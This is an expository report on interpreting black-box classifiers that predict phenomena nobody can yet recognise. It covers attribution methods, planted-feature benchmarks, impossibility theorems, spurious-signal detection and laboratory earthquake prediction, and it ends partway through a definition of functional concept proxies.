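# Explaining what a black-box classifier has learned when it predicts a new kind of phenomenon

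## What a classifier learns, and what it means to have no ground truth

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a class. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a mammogram "later cancer" or "no later cancer". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour can depend on many millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell how a network classifies inputs just by reading those numbers, so people call it a black box. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to find out which properties of the input the program relies on.

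Explaining a classifier that tells cats from dogs is fairly easy, because everyone knows what a cat looks like and can judge whether an explanation makes sense. It is much harder when the classifier predicts something that no expert knows how to recognise. Suppose a network picks out future cancer patients from scans that radiologists consider healthy. There is no list of warning signs to compare its method with. Scientists would also hope that the explanation gives them a lead on the disease, beyond describing how the network works.

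### Training on labelled examples

A network is trained on examples, each with a label that records the outcome or class the network should learn to predict. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* described in 2016. Units in the bottom layer take in raw data such as pixel values. Each unit in the next layer combines the values it receives using a simple mathematical rule and passes the result up, and the top layer produces a score for each class.

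The connection strengths start out more or less arbitrary, so the scores are useless at first. The training procedure measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts each connection strength slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the examples again, often many times. Developers test the finished network on labelled examples kept out of training, because a network that has only memorised its training set will do badly on them.

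Training accepts any calculation on the pixels that brings the scores closer to the labels, and the resulting calculation is spread over a great many connections. The procedure doesn't specify any features to look for, whereas the author of an older diagnostic program would have written one in, perhaps as a rule that counts white specks in the tissue.

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He was training a network to steer a military Humvee from camera images, using his own driving as the right answer. (Steering is not classification, but the network learns in the same way.) The vehicle drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved. Scientific American reports that, after a long series of tests with different images, he found the network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the road's direction, which failed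 at the bridge. The grass was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset at hand but has no stable tie to the phenomenon. Pomerleau could recognize it as a shortcut because he already knew what a road is.

### Three ways for a phenomenon to be new

A classifier can have reliable labels even when nobody knows which features predict them. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave Scientific American the example of a network trained on old mammograms, labeled by which women went on to develop breast cancer. Such a network might pick up markers that no doctor knows about, but its accuracy would still be easy to measure, because the labels record what happened later and don't depend on anyone's reading of the images. But a woman told she was at high risk would have to decide whether to have preventive surgery without anyone being able to tell her what the risk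 factor is.

In other cases the class of event is new. Physicists who look for particle collisions outside known physics have no confirmed examples to label. They can train a classifier on simulated collisions, which rely on a guess about the new particle, or have a program flag collisions that look unlike the rest. Such labels are uncertain, and sometimes there are none. When a prediction and a label disagree, the label may be wrong, so counting disagreements is no longer a reliable measure of the classifier's quality.

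A feature can also be real and have no human name. The philosopher of science Boge (2024) discusses such features in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from the people around it. His name is now used for networks that succeed by using features that do not generalise. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds on a vast and poorly understood dataset by using features that generalise well but for which no human yet has a concept. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who said that DeepMind's program AlphaFold had improved the prediction of a protein's structure from its sequence without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how the two relate.

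These situations overlap. Vedaldi's imagined marker could be a kind of tissue that radiologists can already name but had never connected with later cancer. The discovery would then be a new link between familiar things. The marker could also be a texture without a name, in which case somebody would first have to form the concept and show that it identifies the same thing in other hospitals and on other machines.

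### Two ground truths

Ground truth is the correct answer used to check an attempt. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two ground truths for an explanation of a classifier. The ground truth about the phenomenon is what produces or indicates the predicted event in the world. The ground truth about the model is what the trained model relies on, whether or not this is right about the world. For example, Pomerleau's network relied on grass, so "grass" is the correct answer about the model even though it is wrong about roads.

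An earlier version of the distinction came out of a dispute over Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. In interpretability, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. Applying the rule requires a way to handle features that are not yet included. The interventional approach breaks their statistical ties to the included features, while the observational approach keeps those ties. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how this choice affects the results, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no importance, as they should for a feature the model never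 receives. Observational values gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model does use.

Both answers are defensible, to different questions. A person whose loan application has failed wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so Chen and colleagues recommend attributions that are true to the model. A biologist who ranks genes for further testing cares little which of several correlated genes one particular model happened to select, and for her they prefer attributions that are true to the data. (True to the data is still not the same as true to the phenomenon. The grass was in the data too.)

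To test the biological case, researchers had to create a known right answer. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of their expression values plus noise. Ranking genes by observational values then recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. For a real drug response with unknown causes, there is no such list to check a ranking against, which is what it means to have no ground truth about the phenomenon.

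The ground truth about the model is in a better position, because the model can be run again. Write *h* for the model and *x* for an input, remove a component *S* of the input, and record how much the output changes:

importance of *S* = *h*(*x*) − *h*(*x* without *S*)

Even this is awkward in practice, because removing part of a photograph means putting something in its place, and the replacement may leave artefacts or produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore work with synthetic data, building on a method that other researchers had tried on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with removable beaks and wings. The calculation also requires access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have the data and the predictions but cannot query the model, and acknowledges that explanations true to the model are unavailable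 to them.

### Features in the network, in the explanation and in the world

So far, this report has used the word "feature" in several senses. We can see the differences in how a network that sorts photographs of birds by species handles flamingos.

A network that recognises flamingos in photographs may contain a group of units whose activity rises wherever pink meets black along a curved edge. This is a parametric feature, a pattern encoded in the network itself. A researcher runs an interpretation method that colours the photograph by importance, sees a bright patch over the bird's head, and says that the network uses the bill. The patch is a diagnostic feature, a pattern that people see in the output of such a method. Flamingos do have a bent, black-tipped bill, which they use to filter food from water. The bill is a real-world feature, a stable property of the system under study that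 characterises the phenomenon and is meaningful to the science that studies it.

The three can differ. The units might respond just as strongly to a pink umbrella with a black handle. The bright patch might cover the bill only because the method has a coarse resolution, while the network depends on the neck. Such mismatches do little harm with flamingos, since anybody can look at the bird. With a network trained on Vedaldi's mammograms, researchers would have some units and some bright patches, but would not know whether either corresponded to a real-world feature.

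### From the phenomenon to the explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, put these pieces into a compact notation. Let *f* be the true function that represents the phenomenon, for instance the relation between breast tissue now and cancer later. Training produces a model *h* that approximates *f*. An explanation method *E* takes the model and returns an explanation *g* = *E*(*h*), such as a set of importance scores. With arrows pointing from each approximation to the thing it approximates, the chain is

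*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Reliability is how well *h* matches *f*, or how well the model's predictions match the outcomes. Researchers measure it on examples the model has not seen. Faithfulness is how well *g* matches *h*, or how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Oh and Jin stress that *g* is a model of a model, one step further from the world than *h*. It is disputed whether a reliable model and a faithful explanation together provide knowledge of how *f* works.

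### Ways of producing an explanation

Attribution scores each part of an input for its contribution to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the term only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. It warns against reading the scores as causal effects, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. The best-known tools are SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

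Concept detection starts from an idea people already have, such as "striped". Researchers collect pictures with and without stripes and check whether the network's internal activity separates the two sets. They can then test whether the score for "zebra" rises as the activity moves towards that of the striped pictures.

Researchers can show what a classifier responds to by generating examples with more of it. Google's Deep Dream, released in 2015, alters a photograph to strengthen a chosen unit's response, until birds appear in faces and buildings. Generative morphing changes an example step by step while keeping it realistic. Obermeyer and his colleagues used it on heart tracings, in work that Scientific American covered.

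A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the internal activity of the network under study. It represents that activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features don't come with names, so people try to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model, such as a short decision tree or a formula, fitted to reproduce the black box's predictions or its accuracy. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a "mimic", which auditors train to copy a system they cannot access and then explain with SHAP or LIME. A mimic adds a second source of error, because the explanation approximates the mimic, which itself approximates the original.

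### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, describes how explanations should inform research. Once a network predicts better than the established methods, researchers extract the data it relied on, which he calls the machine view, and compare it with what their field already knows. They have reason to trust the network if the two agree and reason to investigate if they don't. In his thought experiment, a network forecasts heatwaves in Indochina mainly from rising temperatures over the preceding days, and to a lesser extent from air pressure and water vapour. Meteorologists already knew these precursors. In a later summary of the approach by the National University of Singapore (2026), researchers test any hypothesis by experiment, by simulation or against established principles before drawing conclusions about the real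 world.

Oh and Jin cite similar work from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine and several other fields, but a list of fields doesn't show how common such work is. Rawal and colleagues tried to count it by searching titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a database of scholarly articles, for "explainable artificial intelligence", "SHAP" or "interpretable machine learning" together with the name of a science or the phrase "scientific discovery". They found 1,151 articles. A language model read the abstracts for signs that the researchers had used explanations to form new scientific hypotheses, and kept 111. The team checked those by hand and confirmed 56, or 4.9% of the original 1,151. Of the 56, 39 used SHAP.

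They call the 4.9% a lower bound, because nobody checked the 1,040 articles that the language model rejected. They add that the share could be as high as 49% if the language model was wrong about rejected articles as often as about accepted ones (55 of 111). That upper figure deserves little weight, because it would mean that about half of the articles in both groups belonged and the language model sorted them no better than chance. The 70% share for SHAP is probably too high as well, since "SHAP" was a search term and no rival method was. The percentages cover only articles that mention interpretable machine learning, so they don't measure how common this practice is in science as a whole. The count does show that at least 56 published articles have gone from explaining a model to proposing something about the world.

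## Why checks against known features fail for a new phenomenon

Researchers usually test an interpretation method on a problem whose answer they know, then trust it on problems whose answers they don't. Each of the standard checks assumes some knowledge. That knowledge is so easy to get for cats or flamingos that nobody mentions it, but most of it is missing for Vedaldi's imagined mammogram network.

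### What a researcher must know beforehand

The simplest check is for a person to mark the region of an image that matters, or inspect the heatmap (the image coloured by attribution), and judge whether the bright area is in the right place. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, note that climate scientists do this with El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, because they have a good idea of what the map should look like. The check only works if the person knows which region matters in the world and the network uses that same region. The second condition can fail even for a familiar object such as a cat. A heatmap that covers the ears and nose looks sensible, but it doesn't prove that the network based its decision on them. The first condition fails when the person doesn't know what to look for, as when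 a radiologist is asked to mark the future cancer in a scan she considers healthy.

When researchers plant features, they write the rule that generates the labels, so they know which features matter. They still have to show that the network learned that rule and not another that predicts about as well. The result applies to other problems only as far as those problems resemble the planted one.

Checking a network against named concepts requires a list of concepts and a set of example pictures for each one. If the network relies on something that isn't on the list, the listed concepts still get scores, and those scores may look normal.

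Deletion requires the least prior knowledge, because researchers can remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the classifier's score falls without knowing what the pixels depict. They still have to decide what to replace the pixels with and which ones to remove together. Mamalakis and colleagues add that the test only ranks explanation methods against each other. The method with the steepest drop may still have missed features whose removal would have caused a steeper one. Deletion also shows only what the model relies on, so the grass in Pomerleau's images would have passed as an important feature.

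### Benchmarks with planted answers

Mamalakis and colleagues built their benchmark because they wanted something more objective than looking. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and gave neighbouring points the same correlations as in real monthly observations. They then invented a climate response *F* that is a sum of separate local effects:

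*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*₄₅₈) = *C*₁(*x*₁) + *C*₂(*x*₂) + … + *C*₄₅₈(*x*₄₅₈)

Each local function *C*ᵢ is made of straight-line segments with randomly chosen slopes, and equals zero when the temperature at grid point *i* is average. Because the effects add up, the true contribution of grid point *i* is *C*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), which anybody can calculate.

They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the rest, where it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the response, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Then they applied several attribution methods to the network and correlated each heatmap with the true one. Four methods, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, reached an average correlation of about 0.8. Occlusion sets an input to zero and records the change in output. Integrated Gradients moves from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how strongly the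 output responds to each feature along the way. Plain Gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, had an average correlation of almost zero. Gradient was working correctly, but it measures only the effect of a little more warming, and a warm patch of ocean can contribute a lot to the output even if a little more warming would change nothing.

The benchmark also exposed an error that visual inspection would probably have missed. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the units, marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output in a case where the Atlantic lowered it. With a real climate record, a scientist might well have found a physical explanation for that result.

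These checks work only if the network has learned *F* almost perfectly. In a follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), networks that classify images by shape again reached about 99% accuracy, which the paper treats as a condition for a fair test. At lower accuracy, a mismatch between the explanation and *F* could come from a bad explanation or a badly trained network. A classifier that forecasts cancer from healthy-looking scans is unlikely to come near 99%.

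Miró-Nicolau and colleagues dropped this condition in their 2026 framework. They remove a component and take the resulting change in the trained model's output as the right answer, so their classifiers can be mediocre. The one for time series had an F1 score of only 0.63 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect).

They made three datasets. The first contains black-and-white silhouettes of the computer-drawn FunnyBirds, in 47 classes. For the second, they traced the outline of each bird and recorded each point's distance from the centre, so a wing becomes a stretch of a time series. The third is a table with three numbers per row, where the label depends on whether a weighted sum of their sines exceeds 0.6. They scored nine attribution methods by the overlap between estimated and true importance, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not test every method on every dataset.

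On the silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38 for overlap. LIME had the lowest overlap, 0.29, but was the best at separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, scoring 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Gradient and Integrated Gradients had among the highest overlaps but scored at chance on that measure. On the time series, RISE, which hides random parts of the input and measures how the output changes, scored highest at 0.52, while a common version of SHAP scored 0.007. On the tabular data, Gradient scored 0.98 and LIME scored lowest at 0.56.

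Gradient was useless on the climate maps and nearly perfect on the table, and different definitions of the right answer probably explain much of the gap. In the table, "removing" a number means lowering it by one step out of a hundred, and the change in output after such a small step is close to what Gradient computes. On the climate maps, the right answer was the contribution relative to an average ocean. Both definitions are reasonable, but each favours methods that calculate something similar.

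A researcher with a familiar problem can choose a benchmark that resembles it. For a new phenomenon, that choice requires knowing what kind of feature predicts it, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The marker in the breast tissue might be a compact object like a bird's wing, a faint texture across the whole image, or a relation between two distant places. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, which sums local effects, may not represent more complex physical problems. If future cancer shows only in the combination of two tissue properties, neither of which predicts cancer alone, then a correlation of 0.8 on a problem without combinations is weak evidence that the method will find it.

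### When either of two inputs is enough

Two correct methods can give different answers, as in a very small model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(*x*₁, *x*₂). Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The baseline, which stands for "absent", is 0.

Occlusion removes one input at a time:

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

The same happens with the other input, so both get a score of 0.

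A Shapley value is an input's average contribution when the inputs are added to the baseline in every possible order. If *x*₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and *x*₂ then adds nothing. If *x*₂ is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The 2026 framework defines importance by removing one component at a time, so by that definition the zeros would be right and the halves wrong. The climate benchmark could not include this model, because its output is not a sum of separate effects. Either input alone produces an output of 1, so if their effects were added, the two together would produce 2 rather than 1.

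Suppose a scan has two marks, and either is enough to make the network predict cancer. A radiologist who knew that both were early signs of disease would want both on her list, so Shapley values, which credit both, would suit her. If she knew that one was a scratch on the detector, she might ask whether it caused this patient's result. Occlusion would correctly show that it didn't, since the network would have predicted cancer without it. But when nobody knows what either mark is, nobody can tell which method gives the more useful answer, and a researcher who happened to use occlusion would see a blank heatmap, because removing either mark alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

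The deletion check is also inconclusive, because its outcome depends on which pixels the researcher thought of removing together. Deleting one mark leaves the output at 1, as if the marks were irrelevant, but deleting both lowers it to 0.

Disagreements like this also occur with real models. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites work in which SHAP and LIME explanations rarely agreed.

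### Signals that nobody suspects

A planted shortcut is a useful stand-in for an unknown feature because experimenters can add it without telling anyone. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They started from a conflict in the literature. Some researchers had used explanations to expose shortcuts, most famously a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but people in user studies struggled to find shortcuts with similar tools. Adebayo and colleagues observed that the successes often concerned a signal somebody already knew about or suspected.

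They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They planted a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a spurious model if it then moved more than 85% of those images into the contaminated class. To count as normal, a model had to move fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

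Four of the six methods they tested were attribution methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The other two were TCAV, a form of concept detection, and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image.

The heatmaps did well when the image contained a visible signal. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, using a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything over 0.75 is high. For the tag on hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81 and the other three methods about 0.66. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a tag highlighted in the heatmap was poor evidence that the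 network relied on it. For the blurred background, the methods failed even when the blur was present, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on any task.

The closest case to a new phenomenon is a user who doesn't know the signal and looks only at images without it. She can notice a problem only if the heatmaps of a spurious model look different from those of a normal one. In the tag experiment on hands, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the two models were highly similar, at 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps did differ. According to Adebayo and colleagues, none of the methods can conclusively detect an unknown signal, but for these three the scores are less direct evidence for this. In practice, a user has one suspect network and no normal version to compare it with. Even if she had one, a difference between two heatmaps would not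 tell her about a hospital tag that appears in neither image.

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the concepts were the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones, all of which radiologists inspect to judge bone age. When the researchers added the planted signal to this list, TCAV revealed the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the planted signal was not on the list, a statistical test could not distinguish a spurious model's scores from a normal model's. The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so that nobody has to write a list. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

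Influence functions had a similar weakness. Given a test image with the tag, they ranked more tagged training images near the top, which an alert user might notice. But the user would first have to pick a tagged test image, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, with or without an explanation to help them. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These were the median ratings:

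| Help given | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Among people without a warning, the explanations lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, a difference Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants with influence functions also gave the normal model a 3.

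These experiments cover only images, and Adebayo and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other kinds of data. They report that an earlier assessment of attribution methods by Zhou and co-workers reached the same conclusion about signals that are hard to see. The planted signals were also easier in one respect than a texture without a name would be, because anyone told about a tag or a blur knows what to look for.

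Searching the training images by hand may not help, because a network can learn a signal from very few of them. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. The networks became noticeably more likely to assign test images with the same pattern to that class. When the pattern was random noise, one to three altered training images were enough to cause this. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so the usual test on held-out examples would not have shown that the networks had learned the pattern.

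### Different models with the same attributions

Computing the attributions more accurately would not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot guarantee correct answers to some basic questions about a model. The family is defined by two properties. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline set of inputs:

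sum of scores = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Occlusion is not complete, because in the max example its scores add up to 0 while the output differs from the baseline by 1.

The questions are about how the prediction changes when one feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. Someone denied a loan may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

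The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the question is about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine the local behaviour in question with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

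Now let a user apply any rule she likes to turn an attribution into a verdict, such as "the model responds to this feature" or "it doesn't". The sensitivity of her rule is the probability of a correct verdict when the model does respond, and its specificity is the probability of a correct verdict when it doesn't, both taken for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

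specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and says "it responds" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal *f*(*x*) minus the baseline average. If a patient's risk score is 0.5 and the baseline average is 0.2, the attribution is 0.3, whether the risk rises, falls or stays level as the feature increases from the patient's value, because the formula doesn't include the slope. A model can have a different slope at that point and still average 0.2 if its curve also changes elsewhere. The general proof uses the same method with many features to show that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

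Worst cases may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they showed that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both the direction of the effect and whether the effect was large. On simple tabular data, Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but each feature there was a single pixel, and people seldom want to know the effect of one pixel.

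Attributions can still be right despite the theorem. Most methods give the right answer for linear models, and Gradient is reliable if the question is about a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature changed. This works well for a credit score, but somebody would have to know what to change before using it on the mammogram network.

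*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attribution can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas the result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires models with several bends. The paper also includes a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones. This fits the max example, where removing both inputs as a group lowers the output by 1, so the group gets full credit. For a new phenomenon, nobody can list the groups in advance, so the network has to learn them, as it does in *Sum-of-Parts*. Learning a group doesn't establish that it corresponds to anything in the tissue.

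### Checks that need no known features

Defenders of attribution can reply that some checks don't require knowing the right features. In the best-known one, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) computed heatmaps for a trained network and for a network of the same design with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so a method that gives both networks the same heatmap cannot be showing what the trained one learned. Schuster and Boge report that the heatmaps were strikingly similar for most of the methods tested.

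Researchers can run this check on any network, including one that predicts something new, and failing it is a good reason to discard a method. Later work found that methods which pass only positive signals back from output to input tend to ignore the weights in the network's higher layers. Guided Backpropagation is one of these methods, and its results on the hand X-rays fit this finding. It was the best at finding the tag, but it also gave the most similar heatmaps for networks that relied on the tag and networks that didn't, as a method that mostly traces visible edges would.

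Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Occlusion and Shapley values both change when the model changes, so both would pass, yet they disagree about max(*x*₁, *x*₂). SHAP's scores must add up to a quantity that depends on the model, so they can't be independent of the weights, but Bilodeau's theorem still applies to SHAP. A heatmap that correctly shows a network's reliance on a hospital tag would also pass, because a network with random weights doesn't rely on the tag. Randomising the weights can show that an explanation has nothing to do with the trained model, but it can't show that the explanation is the right one for the purpose or that the feature belongs to the disease.

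Schuster and Boge propose a broader set of consistency checks. A single method should explain similar predictions in similar ways and different predictions in different ways, and the same goes for whole models. Only methods that meet this standard should be compared with each other, and their explanations should agree if they are to be trusted. Popular methods have failed at both stages. In one case, researchers shifted all the input data by a constant, and several kinds of heatmap changed even though the network's predictions stayed identical. In another, two radically different predictions had almost the same heatmap.

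Schuster and Boge think that when there is no ground truth, consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. They accept that several methods can agree and all be wrong. They write that future benchmark studies, in which the correct explanation is known, should examine how closely consistency correlates with correctness. Those studies would again have to use planted features, or phenomena that people already understand.

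## What the unknown features might be

If Vedaldi's mammogram network existed and predicted later cancers accurately, it might rely on a quantity that radiologists could have measured all along but took for noise, or on a property of the tissue that nobody has named. It might also use the make of the scanner or traces of how doctors had treated the women. A heatmap could look much the same in each case, but the results would differ when researchers changed the inputs, tested the network at another hospital or built a simpler version of it. Researchers have already encountered most of these possibilities, and one of the best-documented examples comes from artificial earthquakes.

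### A familiar quantity that people took for noise

Large earthquakes recur too slowly on any one fault for seismologists to collect many examples, so some study small faults in the laboratory. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) used a machine that pushes a block between two layers of granular material, which stand in for the crushed rock inside a fault. Stress builds up in the layers until they give way and the block jumps forward. A single experiment can produce hundreds of these "labquakes", and a sensor records the sound throughout. Earlier researchers had studied the sharp clicks that small failures in the layers make shortly before a labquake. For most of the cycle, the recording contains only a faint, irregular signal that people had assumed was noise.

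The team cut the recording into short windows and computed about 100 statistics for each one, including the variance, which measures how widely the signal swings around its average. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the time left until the next labquake. The model outputs a number instead of a class, but we can still ask what it relies on. It received each window without any record of earlier ones, so it couldn't count the seconds since the last slip.

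The random forest's predictions had an R² of 0.89 on labquakes kept out of training. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect. A model that used only the regular spacing of the labquakes reached 0.3. The random forest was accurate throughout the cycle, including long before the first clicks, so the supposed noise had to contain information about the next failure.

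The researchers had chosen the statistics themselves, so they could look up which ones mattered. Variance was the strongest single predictor early in the cycle. Statistics that respond to rare, large values became useful later, once the clicks began. Variance was already a basic statistic, so the researchers only needed a reason to calculate it on a part of the recording that looked worthless.

If a model owes its success to one familiar quantity, a simpler model that receives only that quantity should do nearly as well. Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Fault Friction From Seismic Signals in the Laboratory*, ran this test on a related task, in which the model estimates the friction on the fault at each moment. With all the statistics, R² was above 0.9, and with the variance alone it was 0.82. The variance of a sound wave is proportional to its power, so the team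 could plot friction against power. Labquake cycles that looked different over time followed the same curve. Runs at four different loads gave four separate curves, but these merged into one when the team divided the power by the cube of the load:

friction = *q*(power / load³)

Here *q* is a single curve, which an exponential function fits roughly. A result like this is good evidence that the unknown feature was an old acquaintance. (Seismologists have argued over whether a deep network that forecasts aftershocks relies on anything beyond such simple quantities.)

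Even after a quantity has been identified, it still needs a physical explanation. In *Acoustic Energy Release During the Laboratory Seismic Cycle*, Bolton, Shreedharan and colleagues (2020) describe similar experiments with quartz powder, in which they varied the load, the driving speed and the grain size. With their largest grains, about 10.5 micrometres across, the acoustic variance followed the speed at which the fault slipped. It dropped when they stopped the driving block and rose when they started it again. They attribute the sound to the sliding and breaking of contacts between grains.

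But the variance did not always give early warning. At low driving speeds it stayed low for most of the cycle and rose only near peak stress. With the smallest grains, about 1.7 micrometres across, it did not rise before failure at all, even though the fault was slipping quite fast. A model that learned to rely on variance in coarse powder might well fail in fine powder. Variance would still be a real-world feature with a plausible mechanism, but it would be useful only in a limited range of conditions. Bolton's explanation has not settled the question either. *Machine Learning Predicts the Timing and Shear Stress Evolution of Lab Earthquakes* describes the mechanisms behind these predictions as "poorly resolved" and investigates them by sending seismic waves through the fault.

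The same approach has since produced many more results. *The temporal limits of predicting fault failure* (2022) lists models that estimate a laboratory fault's displacement, thickness and slip speed from its sound, and mentions a public competition with many hundreds of entrants. Real faults are a harder case. They move by centimetres a year, while the block in the 2017 experiment moved at about 5 micrometres a second, or roughly 160 metres a year.

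Even so, the signal has a counterpart outside the laboratory. In Cascadia, on the Pacific coast of North America, one plate slides beneath another in slow episodes about every 14 months. *An exponential build-up in seismic energy suggests a months-long nucleation* (Hulbert, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2020) reports that seismic power there follows this cycle and rises exponentially as the next episode approaches. *Probing slow earthquakes with deep learning* (Rouet-Leduc, 2019) describes a network trained on tremor from Cascadia that also recognised tremor in other subduction zones and on the San Andreas Fault in California. Both findings concern slow slip and don't amount to a forecast of ordinary earthquakes.

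### A real feature for which people have no concept

In the earthquake experiments, the researchers had included the decisive statistic in their own list. Explaining the network's success would be harder if nobody could have listed it. Boge worries about this situation, known as the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Scientists who lack the right concept can't understand why the network succeeds or build their own theory that predicts as well.

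Boge doesn't say that such a network has a concept the scientists lack, because he expects more of a concept. Someone who has the concept of a dog can connect it with legs, pets and danger, revise it after new experiences, and use it on unfamiliar problems. He thinks today's networks contain something more limited, which he calls a functional concept proxy. Take a set of tasks *T*. Something in a network, *x*, is a functional concept proxy relative to *T* if two conditions hold:

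- in every task in *T*, *x* plays the same causal role that a concept would play in a person's reasoning
- in at least one task outside *T*, it does not

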